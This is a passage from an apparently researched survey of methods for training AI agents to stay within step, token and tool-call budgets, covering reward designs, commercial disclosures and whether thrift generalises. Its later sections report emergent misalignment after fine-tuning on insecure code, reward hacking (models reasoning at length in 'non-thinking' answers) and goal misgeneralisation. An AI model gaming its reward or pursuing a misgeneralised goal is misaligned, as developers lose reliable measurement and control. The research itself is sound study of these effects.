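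Compliance also doesn't measure how far an agent overspends. The agents trained with Gate and Gate-Neg generally had small overruns, although neither reward penalizes larger overruns more heavily. Perhaps these agents planned to finish just inside the limit and missed by a step or two.

### Letting the agent run past the limit

Truncation and Gate give identical rewards in the table of scores, but truncation's regret was more than twice Gate's because the rollouts themselves differ in content. For example, in a group of eight rollouts with a budget of 10, one might succeed at step 9 while the other seven are still working at step 10. Under both rewards, the success scores 1 and the others 0. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which gives an advantage of +0.875 to the success and −0.125 to each of the others.

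Under Gate, the seven might continue to step 20, and the update makes all their actions less likely, including those in steps 11 to 20. Under truncation those steps never happen, so the agent never reads a message that it is over budget and gets no training on what to do then.

Giving partial reward for late successes also lets the agent learn when no rollout meets the budget. If none of the eight rollouts succeeds within 10 steps but one succeeds in 13, Gate gives all eight a score of 0 and the training program drops the group. Sigmoid-Gate gives the late success 0.71, more than any failure, so the agent learns from it and can later learn to succeed in fewer steps. This matters most early in training and with tight budgets.

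Truncation did better in the previous section, where no length penalty beat it on both accuracy and length. Those models trained under a fixed limit and were tested on the accuracy and length of their answers. Lamb and colleagues' agents had to stay within whatever budget the prompt stated, and nothing cut them off if they went over. Training with truncation still takes less compute.

### Fewer turns, but more calls in each

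To see whether agents with step budgets batched their calls, Lamb and colleagues counted the larger model's calls per turn in rollouts that finished within budget. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual averaged about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 steps, and between 1.5 and 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained for success alone made about one call per turn at every budget.

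All of them had the same advice to batch their calls, so the advice alone doesn't explain the difference. The general instructions also included writing small chunks of code and checking that everything worked before making an irreversible change. With a budget of 15 steps, the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls per turn and the success-only agent 1.03, so training for success alone seems to have removed the model's existing habit of batching. The budget rewards restored and strengthened that habit. Lamb and colleagues didn't test these rewards without the advice, so it is unknown whether they would have had the same effect.

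Batching doesn't reduce the number of calls. Ten turns with 1.87 calls each make about 19 calls, as do 18 turns with 1.03 calls each. A developer who pays per call would save almost nothing, even though the number of turns fell by 44%.

Batching actions gives an agent fewer chances to notice a mistake. In one training rollout, an agent with two steps left reasoned that it could "batch multiple delete calls in one step". If the first deletion had been wrong, the agent would have found out only after the others had run. In BabyAI, an agent with a budget of 7 turns sent seven moves in a single block and finished the task in four turns. This is efficient as long as the route is right.

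With step and token budgets, the agents generally used more of the resource on harder tasks. They also generally used more when the stated budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. With call budgets, the number of calls rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the stated budget. One possible reason is that an agent has less freedom over calls. The instructions require it to look up each API before using it and to read every page of a list, and each of these requests counts as one call.

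### New budgets, harder tasks and another benchmark

If agents had memorised the six training budgets, their performance would drop at budgets in between. Lamb and colleagues tested the larger AppWorld model at 4, 8, 12, 20, 27, 32 and 36 steps as well as at the training budgets, and the stronger rewards kept their advantage. They also tested call budgets inside and outside the training range, but they tested token budgets only inside it and BabyAI only at its training budgets.

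A second set of 417 AppWorld tasks is harder and includes apps that the agents had not seen. On these tasks too, the stronger rewards generally led to higher within-budget success and compliance than no training or success-only training. The larger model's success kept rising as the budget increased beyond 29 steps, the most it had been given in training, which suggests that it could use the extra steps.

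The test least like the training tasks used ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. The agents received no further training, and most of the budgets, which ran from 2 to 14 steps, were smaller than any they had trained on. Agents trained with the better rewards again generally beat both comparison models, and Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant. Lamb and colleagues had adapted ASTRA to use the same kind of Python code and the same step-budget instructions as AppWorld, so the result shows transfer to new tasks and tools, but not to a different way of acting or of stating the budget.

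No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget. Rate and Dual cap the price, so overspending can stay above the 5% target without the price rising further. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. With a cutoff in place, an agent trained this way is more useful than an untrained one because it is more likely to have finished when the program stops it. But each policy managed only one resource, all the models came from one family, and all the tasks were simulated. A developer who needs to limit both tokens and calls can't assume that two rewards that work separately would work together.

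### What DeepSeek and Kimi K3 disclose

Two commercial developers use related rewards to train models on effort levels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, describes a line in the system prompt that states an effort level b from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the reward subtracts

charge = min(C_max, k(b) × reasoning tokens / reference length)

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

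where b_min is the lowest effort level in training, k₀ is the price at that level, and τ controls how quickly the price falls as effort rises. Each increase of τ in effort cuts the price per token to 37% of what it was. As in Lamb and colleagues' training, the update compares a response only with others to the same prompt at the same setting.

DeepSeek gives a mathematical reason for the exponential. Suppose the benefit of one more token, in added probability of success, shrinks as a × e^(−ℓ/s) after ℓ tokens. The model should stop when that benefit equals the price. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

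best length = constant + (s/τ) × b

If s is 2,000 tokens and τ is 25, each 25-point increase in effort adds 2,000 tokens, whether from 50 to 75 or from 75 to 100. On a problem where further thought stays useful for longer, s is larger, so the same increase in effort adds more tokens.

An effort level therefore penalizes length without capping it, so a hard enough problem can justify a very long answer at any setting.

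Once the charge on a long rollout reaches the ceiling C_max, further tokens add nothing to it, so it gives the agent no further incentive to be brief. Rollouts reach the ceiling sooner at low effort, because the charge per token is higher. For example, if the ceiling were 0.5 and the charge at low effort were 0.5 per 10,000 tokens, a rollout would reach the ceiling after 10,000 tokens. At a fifth of that rate, it would take 50,000. How often rollouts reach the ceiling depends on constants that DeepSeek did not publish.

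In DeepSeek's tests, the effort setting worked on agent tasks as well as on single answers. Raising effort from 25 to 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens and increased success from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Most of the gain came before the last step to 100, which made agent rollouts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. When DeepSeek ran the model inside three different agent programs, token use always rose with effort, but success often levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. The public interface offers levels of 50, 75 and 100.

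For teams of agents, DeepSeek penalizes delay instead. The training program identifies which events in a run depended on others, converts tokens to time at fixed rates, adds the measured running time of tools, and bases the penalty on the slowest chain of dependent events. This avoids most of the noise in elapsed time without treating every step as equally long. The reward also includes a bonus for delegating and communicating. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, the team completed 30.0% of attempts within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. The comparison uses the same time limit for both but does not control for computation.

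Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. Lamb and colleagues describe the method as training a separate expert model for each level, with a reward that drops abruptly at that level's limit, then training one model to imitate them all (distillation). An expert that always has the same limit can learn it without reading a number. The final model only has to associate each effort level with a way of working. This is easier than following any budget a user might type, but less flexible.

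Gate-Neg is Lamb and colleagues' version of Kimi K3's step, and Linear-Cost is their version of DeepSeek's charge. Linear-Cost had lower regret (3.75 points, compared with 6.00 for Gate-Neg), but Gate-Neg had better compliance. These results came from much smaller models with numerical budgets, so they don't show which company has the better method.

### Deciding whether another call is worthwhile

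An agent can see from its balance how many calls it has left, but it also has to judge whether another call would help. OTC-PO, the method under which the 27-billion-parameter model in an earlier section nearly stopped using tools, addresses this without stating a budget, by comparing each rollout with the correct one in its group that used the fewest calls. If two correct rollouts use 3 and 5 calls, OTC-PO scores the one with 3 higher, while Gate with a budget of 10 would score them equally. OTC-PO therefore encourages an agent to save calls however many it uses, but it can't teach the agent to use more when a user allows more. Comparing rollouts also gives the agent only indirect evidence of when a particular call is needed.

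Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give the agent that evidence explicitly. In one of their tasks, a model answers a factual question either from memory or after one search, and searching multiplies the reward by a discount γ. It should search when

chance of being right after a search × γ ≥ chance of being right from memory

If a search would make the model right 80% of the time and γ is 0.75, the value of searching is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the model should search only if its chance of being right from memory is 60% or less. The rule requires an estimate of that chance, and models are poor at estimating it. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple statistical correction, fitted to separate questions, reduced the gap to 0.029. Calibrate-Then-Act puts the corrected estimate in the prompt and lets the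 model decide whether to search.

Another task requires the model to write code that reads a data file in an unknown format. The model can test one feature of the format or run its code to see the result, and each type of action reduces the reward by its own factor. A separate, smaller model predicts the format from the file's name. It is right about 67% of the time, which is roughly the best possible because the researchers chose the formats partly at random. The prompt also includes the smaller model's probabilities.

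Ding, Tomlin and Durrett found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the discounted reward didn't teach agents to adjust to these probabilities by themselves. Training with the estimates in the prompt worked better. Yet Qwen3-8B could already follow the best strategy in a simple game where the probabilities were given. In the game, one of several boxes holds a prize, and the player can either check a box, which multiplies the reward by γ, or commit to one. The best strategy is to commit once some box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise to check the likeliest box. With γ at 0.8 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, committing at once is worth 0.7, while checking until the prize's location is certain is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.75. So the model struggled in the realistic tasks partly because it lacked good estimates, and changing the budget reward would not supply them.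 But the method needs a way to produce those estimates, which is harder for an open-ended task than for a file name.

A separate program can also make part of the decision before the agent starts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, train a program that decides how many tools from a ranked list to offer for each task. If only one more tool is under consideration, the program should add it when

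(chance that it completes the set of tools the task needs) / (cost of the tool) ≥ price

At a price of 0.12, a tool that costs 1 unit needs a 12% chance of completing the set to be offered, and one that costs 2 units needs 24%. In a simulated retail service, this rule cut the number of information tools offered from 7 to 4.4 with comparable success, without training the agent. But offering fewer tools doesn't limit how often the agent calls the ones it has.

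All these methods maximise success under a given budget or price. Conformal constrained policy optimisation instead minimises cost for a given level of reliability, which the user specifies, by training one model to decide which other models and tools to run. A statistical technique called conformal prediction sets the threshold for accepting an answer, so that the error rate stays near the level the user chose. In the earlier example with a cheap and an expensive method, a user who required 75% success would get an agent that uses each method half the time, at an average cost of 6 units. Setting an average limit of 6 units would produce the same agent. The better choice depends on which number the user knows, such as an error rate fixed by contract or a budget of $5 for a task.

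## Whether savings carry over to new budgets and tasks

A developer can train an agent on only a few budgets and one collection of tasks, but users will bring others. A frugal agent should keep saving when the budget or the subject changes. However, an agent that always works briefly will also keep saving, even on tasks that need more work. A drop in tokens or searches on a new task is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the agent's accuracy.

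### Budgets outside the training range

*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), like the work of Lamb and colleagues, tested agents on budgets not used in training. Its method, AnySearch, trains a model to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each search uses one unit of the budget.

Over the first 100 training steps, the program lowers the budget from 5 searches to 1, with 20 steps at each level. Before every turn, it shows the model how many searches it has used and how many remain, and prompts it to consider whether another search is worthwhile. For the last 400 steps, the program removes both aids and gives only the total budget in the prompt. It draws this budget from 1 to 5, favouring the levels where the model has been least accurate.

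A correct answer earns 0.5, and there are smaller terms for format and length. Correct answers also earn a bonus for saving searches:

bonus = 0.3 × share of attempts that are correct × unused share of the budget × relative economy

Among correct attempts, relative economy is 1 for the one with the fewest searches, 0 for the one with the most, and in between for the rest. If the budget is 5 and three of five attempts succeed, using 1, 2 and 3 searches, their bonuses are 0.144, 0.054 and 0. Wrong answers get no bonus, and the bonus is smaller on questions the model usually gets wrong.

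With a budget of 5 searches, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven sets of questions, five of which were not used in training, while the best rival averaged 40.3%. On Bamboogle, which has 125 two-step questions, accuracy rose from about 38% with 3 searches to 40% with 5 and 42% with 8. A budget of 8 is outside the training range, but the gain from 5 to 8 amounts to two or three questions.

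Sun and colleagues' efficiency figures don't support their conclusion that the agent searches in proportion to its budget. They report both accuracy and correct answers per search, and dividing the first by the second gives searches per question. The table shows this number for the Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA (another set of multi-step questions) and for Search-R1 (an agent trained only for correct answers).

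| Budget | AnySearch accuracy | Searches per correct answer | Searches per question | Search-R1 accuracy | Searches per correct answer | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 3.28 | 1.27 | 36.5% | 4.15 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 2.96 | 1.17 | 37.2% | 4.65 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 2.82 | 1.12 | 37.5% | 4.72 | 1.77 |

Across three models and four question sets, AnySearch agents averaged between 1.06 and 1.27 searches per question. In 11 of the 12 combinations, they searched slightly less with a budget of 6 than with a budget of 4. The unfamiliar budgets were an easy test because an agent that usually searches once has little to adjust when its budget goes from 5 to 6. The reward explains the pattern because it increases with every unused search. Lamb and colleagues' agents, most of which were not rewarded for saving steps, generally used more steps when more were available.

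AnySearch saved searches without losing accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared one AnySearch model with a control trained without the bonus, on about 12,500 questions. The AnySearch model correctly answered 417 questions that the control missed, and missed 77 that the control answered correctly. It had searches left in only 41 of those 77. But the control averaged only about 1.5 searches, so the comparison can't show what a more persistent agent would have found. On HotpotQA, the agent allowed six searches got 60% of questions wrong and left almost five searches unused on average.

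When the balance was hidden at test time, models that had seen it throughout training did worse than models that lost access to it partway through, especially at low budgets. Showing the balance again to a trained AnySearch model made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues infer that the model tracks its budget internally, but it makes only about one search per question, so it has very little to track.

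### From mathematics to other subjects

Most length training uses mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. Three methods trained this way have results on other subjects.

On three general tests, LACONIC's answers were 44% shorter than those of its GRPO control. The reduction from the original model could be larger.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, use a method called Dynamic Outlier Truncation. Only when every attempt at a problem is correct, it cuts off any attempt that runs more than three standard deviations past the group's average length. If the attempts average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, the method cuts off a 2,000-token attempt at 1,600 tokens. That attempt loses its final answer, so its reward drops from 1 to 0. Fewer than 0.5% of attempts are long enough to be cut.

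*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on concise examples, then penalises whatever it writes after first reaching the correct result. A correct 4,000-token response that reaches the result at token 3,000 receives a penalty of 0.25. The method does not penalise the model for correcting an early mistake.

The table compares each trained model with the original model, except for LACONIC, which it compares with the GRPO control. GPQA tests graduate-level science, MMLU tests general knowledge, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents.

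| Training on mathematics | Test | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, 1.5B model | GPQA | 28.9% → 27.2% | 2,229 → 1,167 |
| | LSAT (law school admission) | 24.6% → 24.5% | 3,426 → 1,923 |
| | MMLU | 43.3% → 43.4% | 719 → 497 |
| Outlier truncation, 1.5B model | GPQA | 35.4% → 36.6% | 9,826 → 4,791 |
| | MMLU | 49.3% → 49.7% | 2,814 → 1,709 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 16.4% → 22.6% | 13,706 → 6,903 |
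| Penalty after the first correct result, 8B model | GPQA | 55.5% → 58.5% | 7,284 → 4,931 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,130 → 620 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 73.1% → 71.3% | 10,261 → 9,416 |
| | LongBench v2 | 39.7% → 37.6% | 2,980 → 2,559 |

LACONIC scores close to chance on GPQA and the LSAT, so its accuracy there could not have fallen much. Its MMLU result is better evidence that the savings carry over to new tasks, because the model used 31% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

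The 8-billion-parameter model saved 50% on MATH-500 and 45% on commonsense questions, but only 14% on long documents and 8% on code. The smaller savings may mean that the training carried over poorly. But a frugal model would also save less where it had less waste to cut, and the penalty targets repeated checking after the answer, which could be less common in code.

Brevity can also carry over to tasks where it lowers accuracy. In the same experiments, Kimi k1.5's length penalty, which compares each answer's length with that of other attempts, shortened code answers by 39%, and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 69.4%.

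Habits may spread like this because one policy writes every answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary reinforcement learning, answers grew longer even on problems the model already solved every time, where the reward gave it no reason to change. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems. If this means that rechecking spread from hard problems to easy ones, a habit of skipping it could spread from mathematics to science in the same way, without the model judging what the science question needs.

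There is little evidence on whether savings carry over to new tools, which are a harder test. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. After training, it wrote 1,118 tokens instead of 1,415 and scored about the same, but it still took 3.03 steps per task. AnySearch's agents used the same search engine in training and testing, and Lamb and colleagues' agents controlled new apps, but through the same kind of code. Wang and Xu's training on coloured balls carried over to coins and arrows but not to writing scripts, which suggests that changing the form of the work may matter more than changing the names of the tools.

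### When nobody states a budget

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each training prompt contained three mathematics problems, and the whole response had to fit within a fixed token limit. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, for example, a model that used 4,000 on the first problem had 1,120 left for the other two. The prompt did not state this limit. The reward was the share of problems solved plus a term for the right format, with no penalty for length.

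They then tested the models on single problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens on five benchmarks than before training. Its accuracy rose on three but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on all five. Its largest gain, 13.3 points on AIME 2025, is equivalent to four of the 30 problems.

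The agents were never given a stated budget, so they can't have made these savings by following one. They may have learned to be frugal in general, to save only the resource being metered, or just a habit of brevity.

A further test, with up to five problems in the prompt, suggests that the smaller model learned a habit. The table shows the average length of the whole response on AMC 2023, which is the tokens per problem reported by Yang and colleagues multiplied by the number of problems.

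| Problems in the prompt | Original: accuracy | Original: total tokens | Trained: accuracy | Trained: total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 5,713 | 87.5% | 2,637 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 9,394 | 83.3% | 3,410 |
| 3 | 55.0% | 16,287 | 72.5% | 4,128 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 12,000 | 57.5% | 4,744 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 22,920 | 50.0% | 5,065 |

The trained model was more accurate at every prompt size, but its average total never passed 5,120 tokens, although the test allowed more than six times that. The same is true on AIME 2025 and Minerva. With five problems per prompt, it got half of them wrong and left most of the available tokens unused. It seems to have learned roughly how long a whole response should be.

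### Larger allowances after training under a fixed cap

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models trained under a token cap can use more tokens when the limit is raised. They trained small Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with GRPO and plain truncation, then tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025 with increasing limits. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B before training and after training with an 8k-token cap on either DeepScaleR (competition-level problems) or GSM8K (much easier ones).

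| Limit in the test | Original | Trained on hard problems | Trained on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

The model trained on hard problems was 41 points ahead of the original at the training cap but 22 points behind at a 64k-token limit, because its accuracy stopped rising once the limit reached 16k. With a 4k training cap, the reversal was larger, from 34.8 points ahead to 30.2 behind, and the average answer at the 64k limit fell from about 27,300 tokens to 5,000. All 18 training runs on DeepScaleR, which covered three model families with two caps each, showed the same reversal.

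Part of the trained model's lead at low limits comes from finishing its answers before the limit. The original model reached the 8k limit on 95% of AIME attempts. When Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the original at 4k and made it answer immediately, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA.

They also tried to make the 4k-trained model think longer by deleting its final answer and adding "Wait" up to four times. With a 64k limit, this added about 2,600 tokens and left its AIME accuracy unchanged. They conclude that training changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops. The test is not decisive, because the model still wrote far less than the 27,300 tokens the original model wrote.

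The damage seems to arise because a cap gives zero reward to any attempt that exceeds it, even one that would have succeeded, so training discourages long attempts in general. Easy problems fit within the cap more often, which would explain why training on GSM8K did less harm. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened reasoning reproduced the damage without any reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on naturally short reasoning did not. Making the model answer when it reached the cap in training mostly prevented the loss at high limits, but it also removed most of the gain at low ones. None of the remedies tested prevented the loss while keeping the gain.

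A token cap during training does more harm to a model that already uses long reasoning well. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of DeepSeek model with a 4k cap and tested them with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.1 points, the 7-billion model lost 0.3, and the 32-billion model lost 7.1. When trained with an 8k cap instead, the largest model gained 0.8 points. Good results from small models don't reliably predict how the same cap will affect a stronger one.

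The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same failure in the Kimi Team's own models and calls it length-overfitting. The team's response, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In the first, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's budget scores 0, but only if the model already solves that problem often enough. In the second, the model can write up to the maximum length and only correctness counts. Each problem's budget is a percentile of the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. With a solve-rate threshold of 60% and a budget of 3,000 tokens, a correct 4,000-token answer in the first phase scores 0 on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, and 1 on a problem it solves 30% of the time.

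At the usual token limits, the Toggle schedule cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These results don't show how much a higher token limit helps the trained model, though Toggle is meant to preserve its ability to benefit from one.

Lamb and colleagues' agents did keep improving at budgets larger than any in their training. Their prompts stated a budget that varied from task to task, whereas the Qwen model had a single cap that its prompts did not mention. Stating the budget only at test time does not replace this training, because Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models without it largely ignore a stated budget.

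### Thrift or a habit of brevity

One useful sign is whether a model still uses more tokens on harder tasks. The table compares tokens per answer on MATH-500 and on AIME 2025, which is much harder, and gives the ratio of AIME tokens to MATH-500 tokens.

| Training | MATH-500 tokens | AIME tokens | Ratio | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared allowance, 1.5B | 3,099 → 1,868 | 8,482 → 3,173 | 2.7 → 1.7 | 40.0% → 33.3% |
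| Shared allowance, 4B | 5,136 → 3,713 | 20,773 → 17,498 | 4.0 → 4.7 | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Outlier truncation with an 8k cap, 1.5B | 5,483 → 1,423 | 15,604 → 5,143 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 23.5% → 34.2% |
| Penalty after the first correct result, 8B | 4,837 → 2,403 | 17,402 → 11,965 | 3.6 → 5.0 | 68.5% → 62.4% |
| Comparison with other attempts, 8B | 4,837 → 1,734 | 17,402 → 7,475 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 68.5% → 50.2% |

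The first model cut most on the harder problems, and its accuracy on AIME fell. The next two made their largest percentage cuts on the easier problems and improved on the harder ones, as a thrifty model would. The model in the last row also spent relatively more on hard problems than before, but it still lost 18 points. A rising ratio of spending on hard problems to spending on easy ones therefore rules out a fixed stopping point, but it doesn't show that the model spends enough.

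The same model can cut its token use by similar amounts on two tests but lose much more accuracy on one of them. After training with the 8k cap, Qwen3.5-4B used 78% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench with a 64k limit and lost 1 point of accuracy. On AIME, with the same limit, it used 77% fewer tokens and lost about 25 points. The LiveCodeBench loss may be an underestimate, since the original model still ran out of tokens on 45% of those tasks.

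## Whether agents learn frugality in general or only the limit they trained under

A model trained to write shorter mathematics also writes less when the subject is science, but that doesn't show that it would save resources other than tokens. Before calling an agent frugal in general, a developer has to rule out that it has only learned to follow a stated budget, to save the metered resource, or to be brief out of fixed habit.

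### The inference problem

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation can help. For general frugality against meter-specific saving,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if frugal / chance if meter-specific)

Suppose a developer initially thinks an agent is four times as likely to learn to save only the metered resource as to learn general frugality. Training then cuts its tool calls from 30 to 4 without lowering its success rate. Both kinds of agent would almost certainly produce that result, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds of general frugality stay at 1 to 4. A larger cut in tool calls would not change those odds.

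Some uncounted resources provide better evidence of general frugality than others. Suppose there is a 20% probability that an agent has learned general frugality rather than only to save on calls. If it also reads less text, that has perhaps a 90% chance under general frugality and a 60% chance if it saves only on calls, because fewer calls return less text anyway. The probability of general frugality rises from 20% to 27%. A drop in reasoning tokens is stronger evidence, because the agent could have used more of them to replace calls. The chances of that drop might be 90% and 10%, which would raise the probability from 20% to 69%.

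The reward may also favour one disposition. Suppose an agent can solve a task with 4 calls and 1,000 reasoning tokens, or with 3 calls and 3,000 tokens, and the developer deducts 0.02 from a reward of 1 for each call. The first solution earns 0.92 and the second 0.94, so training pushes the agent to use 2,000 more tokens to save one call. If the reward is instead 1 for any success within a budget of 5 calls, the two solutions tie. With a budget of 3 calls, only the second succeeds. The four lessons earn equal rewards only when the agent can't save the counted resource by using more of the uncounted ones.

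Which solution in the example is more economical depends on whether a call is worth more than 2,000 tokens. An agent can't be frugal in general without some idea of what uncounted resources are worth, and it can't learn that from a reward that counts only calls.

### The case for a general lesson

General frugality may be simpler to learn than separate habits for calls, tokens and money, because it takes one rule instead of three. A language model might not even have to learn that rule from scratch, because its training text includes many descriptions of people who plan ahead and avoid waste. Charging for calls might strengthen a frugal character the model can already imitate, and that character would use less of other resources too.

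Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment, and they report that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations has produced rates of up to 40%.

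Learning to exploit a faulty reward can have a similar effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which such learning led to broader misalignment, one by Taylor and colleagues on harmless tasks and one by MacDiarmid and colleagues in production reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely.

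Some evidence also suggests that the broad lesson is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad lesson is at least as easy to learn as the narrow one, although another schedule might have produced an exception.

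Skills can spread in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of reinforcement learning that included no search or browsing tasks. But the score measures correct answers, not how many searches they took.

### Why a bad trait spreading says little about thrift

The biggest difference is the apparent reason for the behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. They hypothesise that the spread of misalignment depends on the intention the model's answers seem to express. Insecure code suggests malice when nobody asked for it, but not when it is for a lesson on security. An agent with a budget in its prompt resembles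 the model that was asked for insecure code. It makes few calls because the user asked for few, so its behaviour gives little sign of a thrifty character.

Developers may also need much stronger evidence to rely on a useful trait than to worry about a harmful one. A model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time is alarming, but avoiding waste at that rate would not make an agent frugal.

Fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly can also change it unevenly. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour with 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no change, so the prompts alone did not cause the misalignment. If frugality spread in a similar way, an agent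 might become careful with tokens and money but remain careless with other people's servers.

How far a trait spreads also seems to depend on what the model already knows. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data that varied how much of the misaligned behaviour models saw before the narrow training. As that share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the ratio of the spread from a hard task to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Ordinary text contains plenty of advice about saving money and time but probably much less about saving tool calls, so thrift might spread more easily to some resources than to others.

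Finally, emergent misalignment may be less robust than the headline rates suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that apparent recovery came from differences in response length between the two sets of training examples. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The risk of mistaking a superficial change in length for a change in character is even greater in budget training, where developers are often trying to change length.

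### The case for meter-specific saving

Training doesn't penalize the use of uncounted resources, so an agent that uses them to avoid a charge gets more reward. We can predict from this that it will learn to do so, without assuming anything about its character. The main objection is that the agent has to discover the substitution first. If reasoning rarely replaces a tool call in the training tasks, or a cap on thinking prevents it, the reward has nothing to reinforce.

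Experiments show that simpler agents can learn a goal that merely coincides with the intended one during training. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, whose agent collected keys instead of opening chests, also trained an agent to reach a coin at the far end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent less likely to ignore it.

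In 2022, Shah and colleagues described a case closer to wasteful tool use. They gave the language model Gopher a prompt with worked examples in which it asked the user for two unknown values before calculating an answer. When a new problem had no unknown values, the model still asked a needless question. The habit came from examples in the prompt rather than from reinforcement learning, but the cause was similar, since every example had made asking look like part of the task.

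An agent charged for calls could likewise learn to make fewer calls rather than to avoid waste. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as every saving that matters reduces the number of calls.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, where the agent does well on a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies reward hacking in small grid worlds adapted from earlier safety research, and finds that reinforcement learning does not correct it. AutoThink's models hacked their reward by reasoning at length in answers that counted as "non-thinking", a problem that measuring reasoning more accurately fixes. An agent that stops after 4 calls when making 20 would have earned more reward has misgeneralised. Its reward was right but its training tasks were too alike, so it needs more varied training.

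### The case for budget-following and for plain brevity

The strongest experimental evidence that agents follow budgets comes from training in which the stated budget varies from task to task, as in the experiments by Lamb and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related method, in which the model receives an effort setting and a penalty proportional to length. Varying the setting teaches the model to match its token use to the request.

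The wording of the prompts makes agents less likely to learn frugality in general. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments with budgets for API calls, the prompt says that "Thinking and plain code are free". With token budgets, it says that the environment's replies are free. An agent that follows these instructions has no reason to economise on anything except the budgeted resource. The general instructions even encourage the agent to check some additional data to make sure it has missed nothing.

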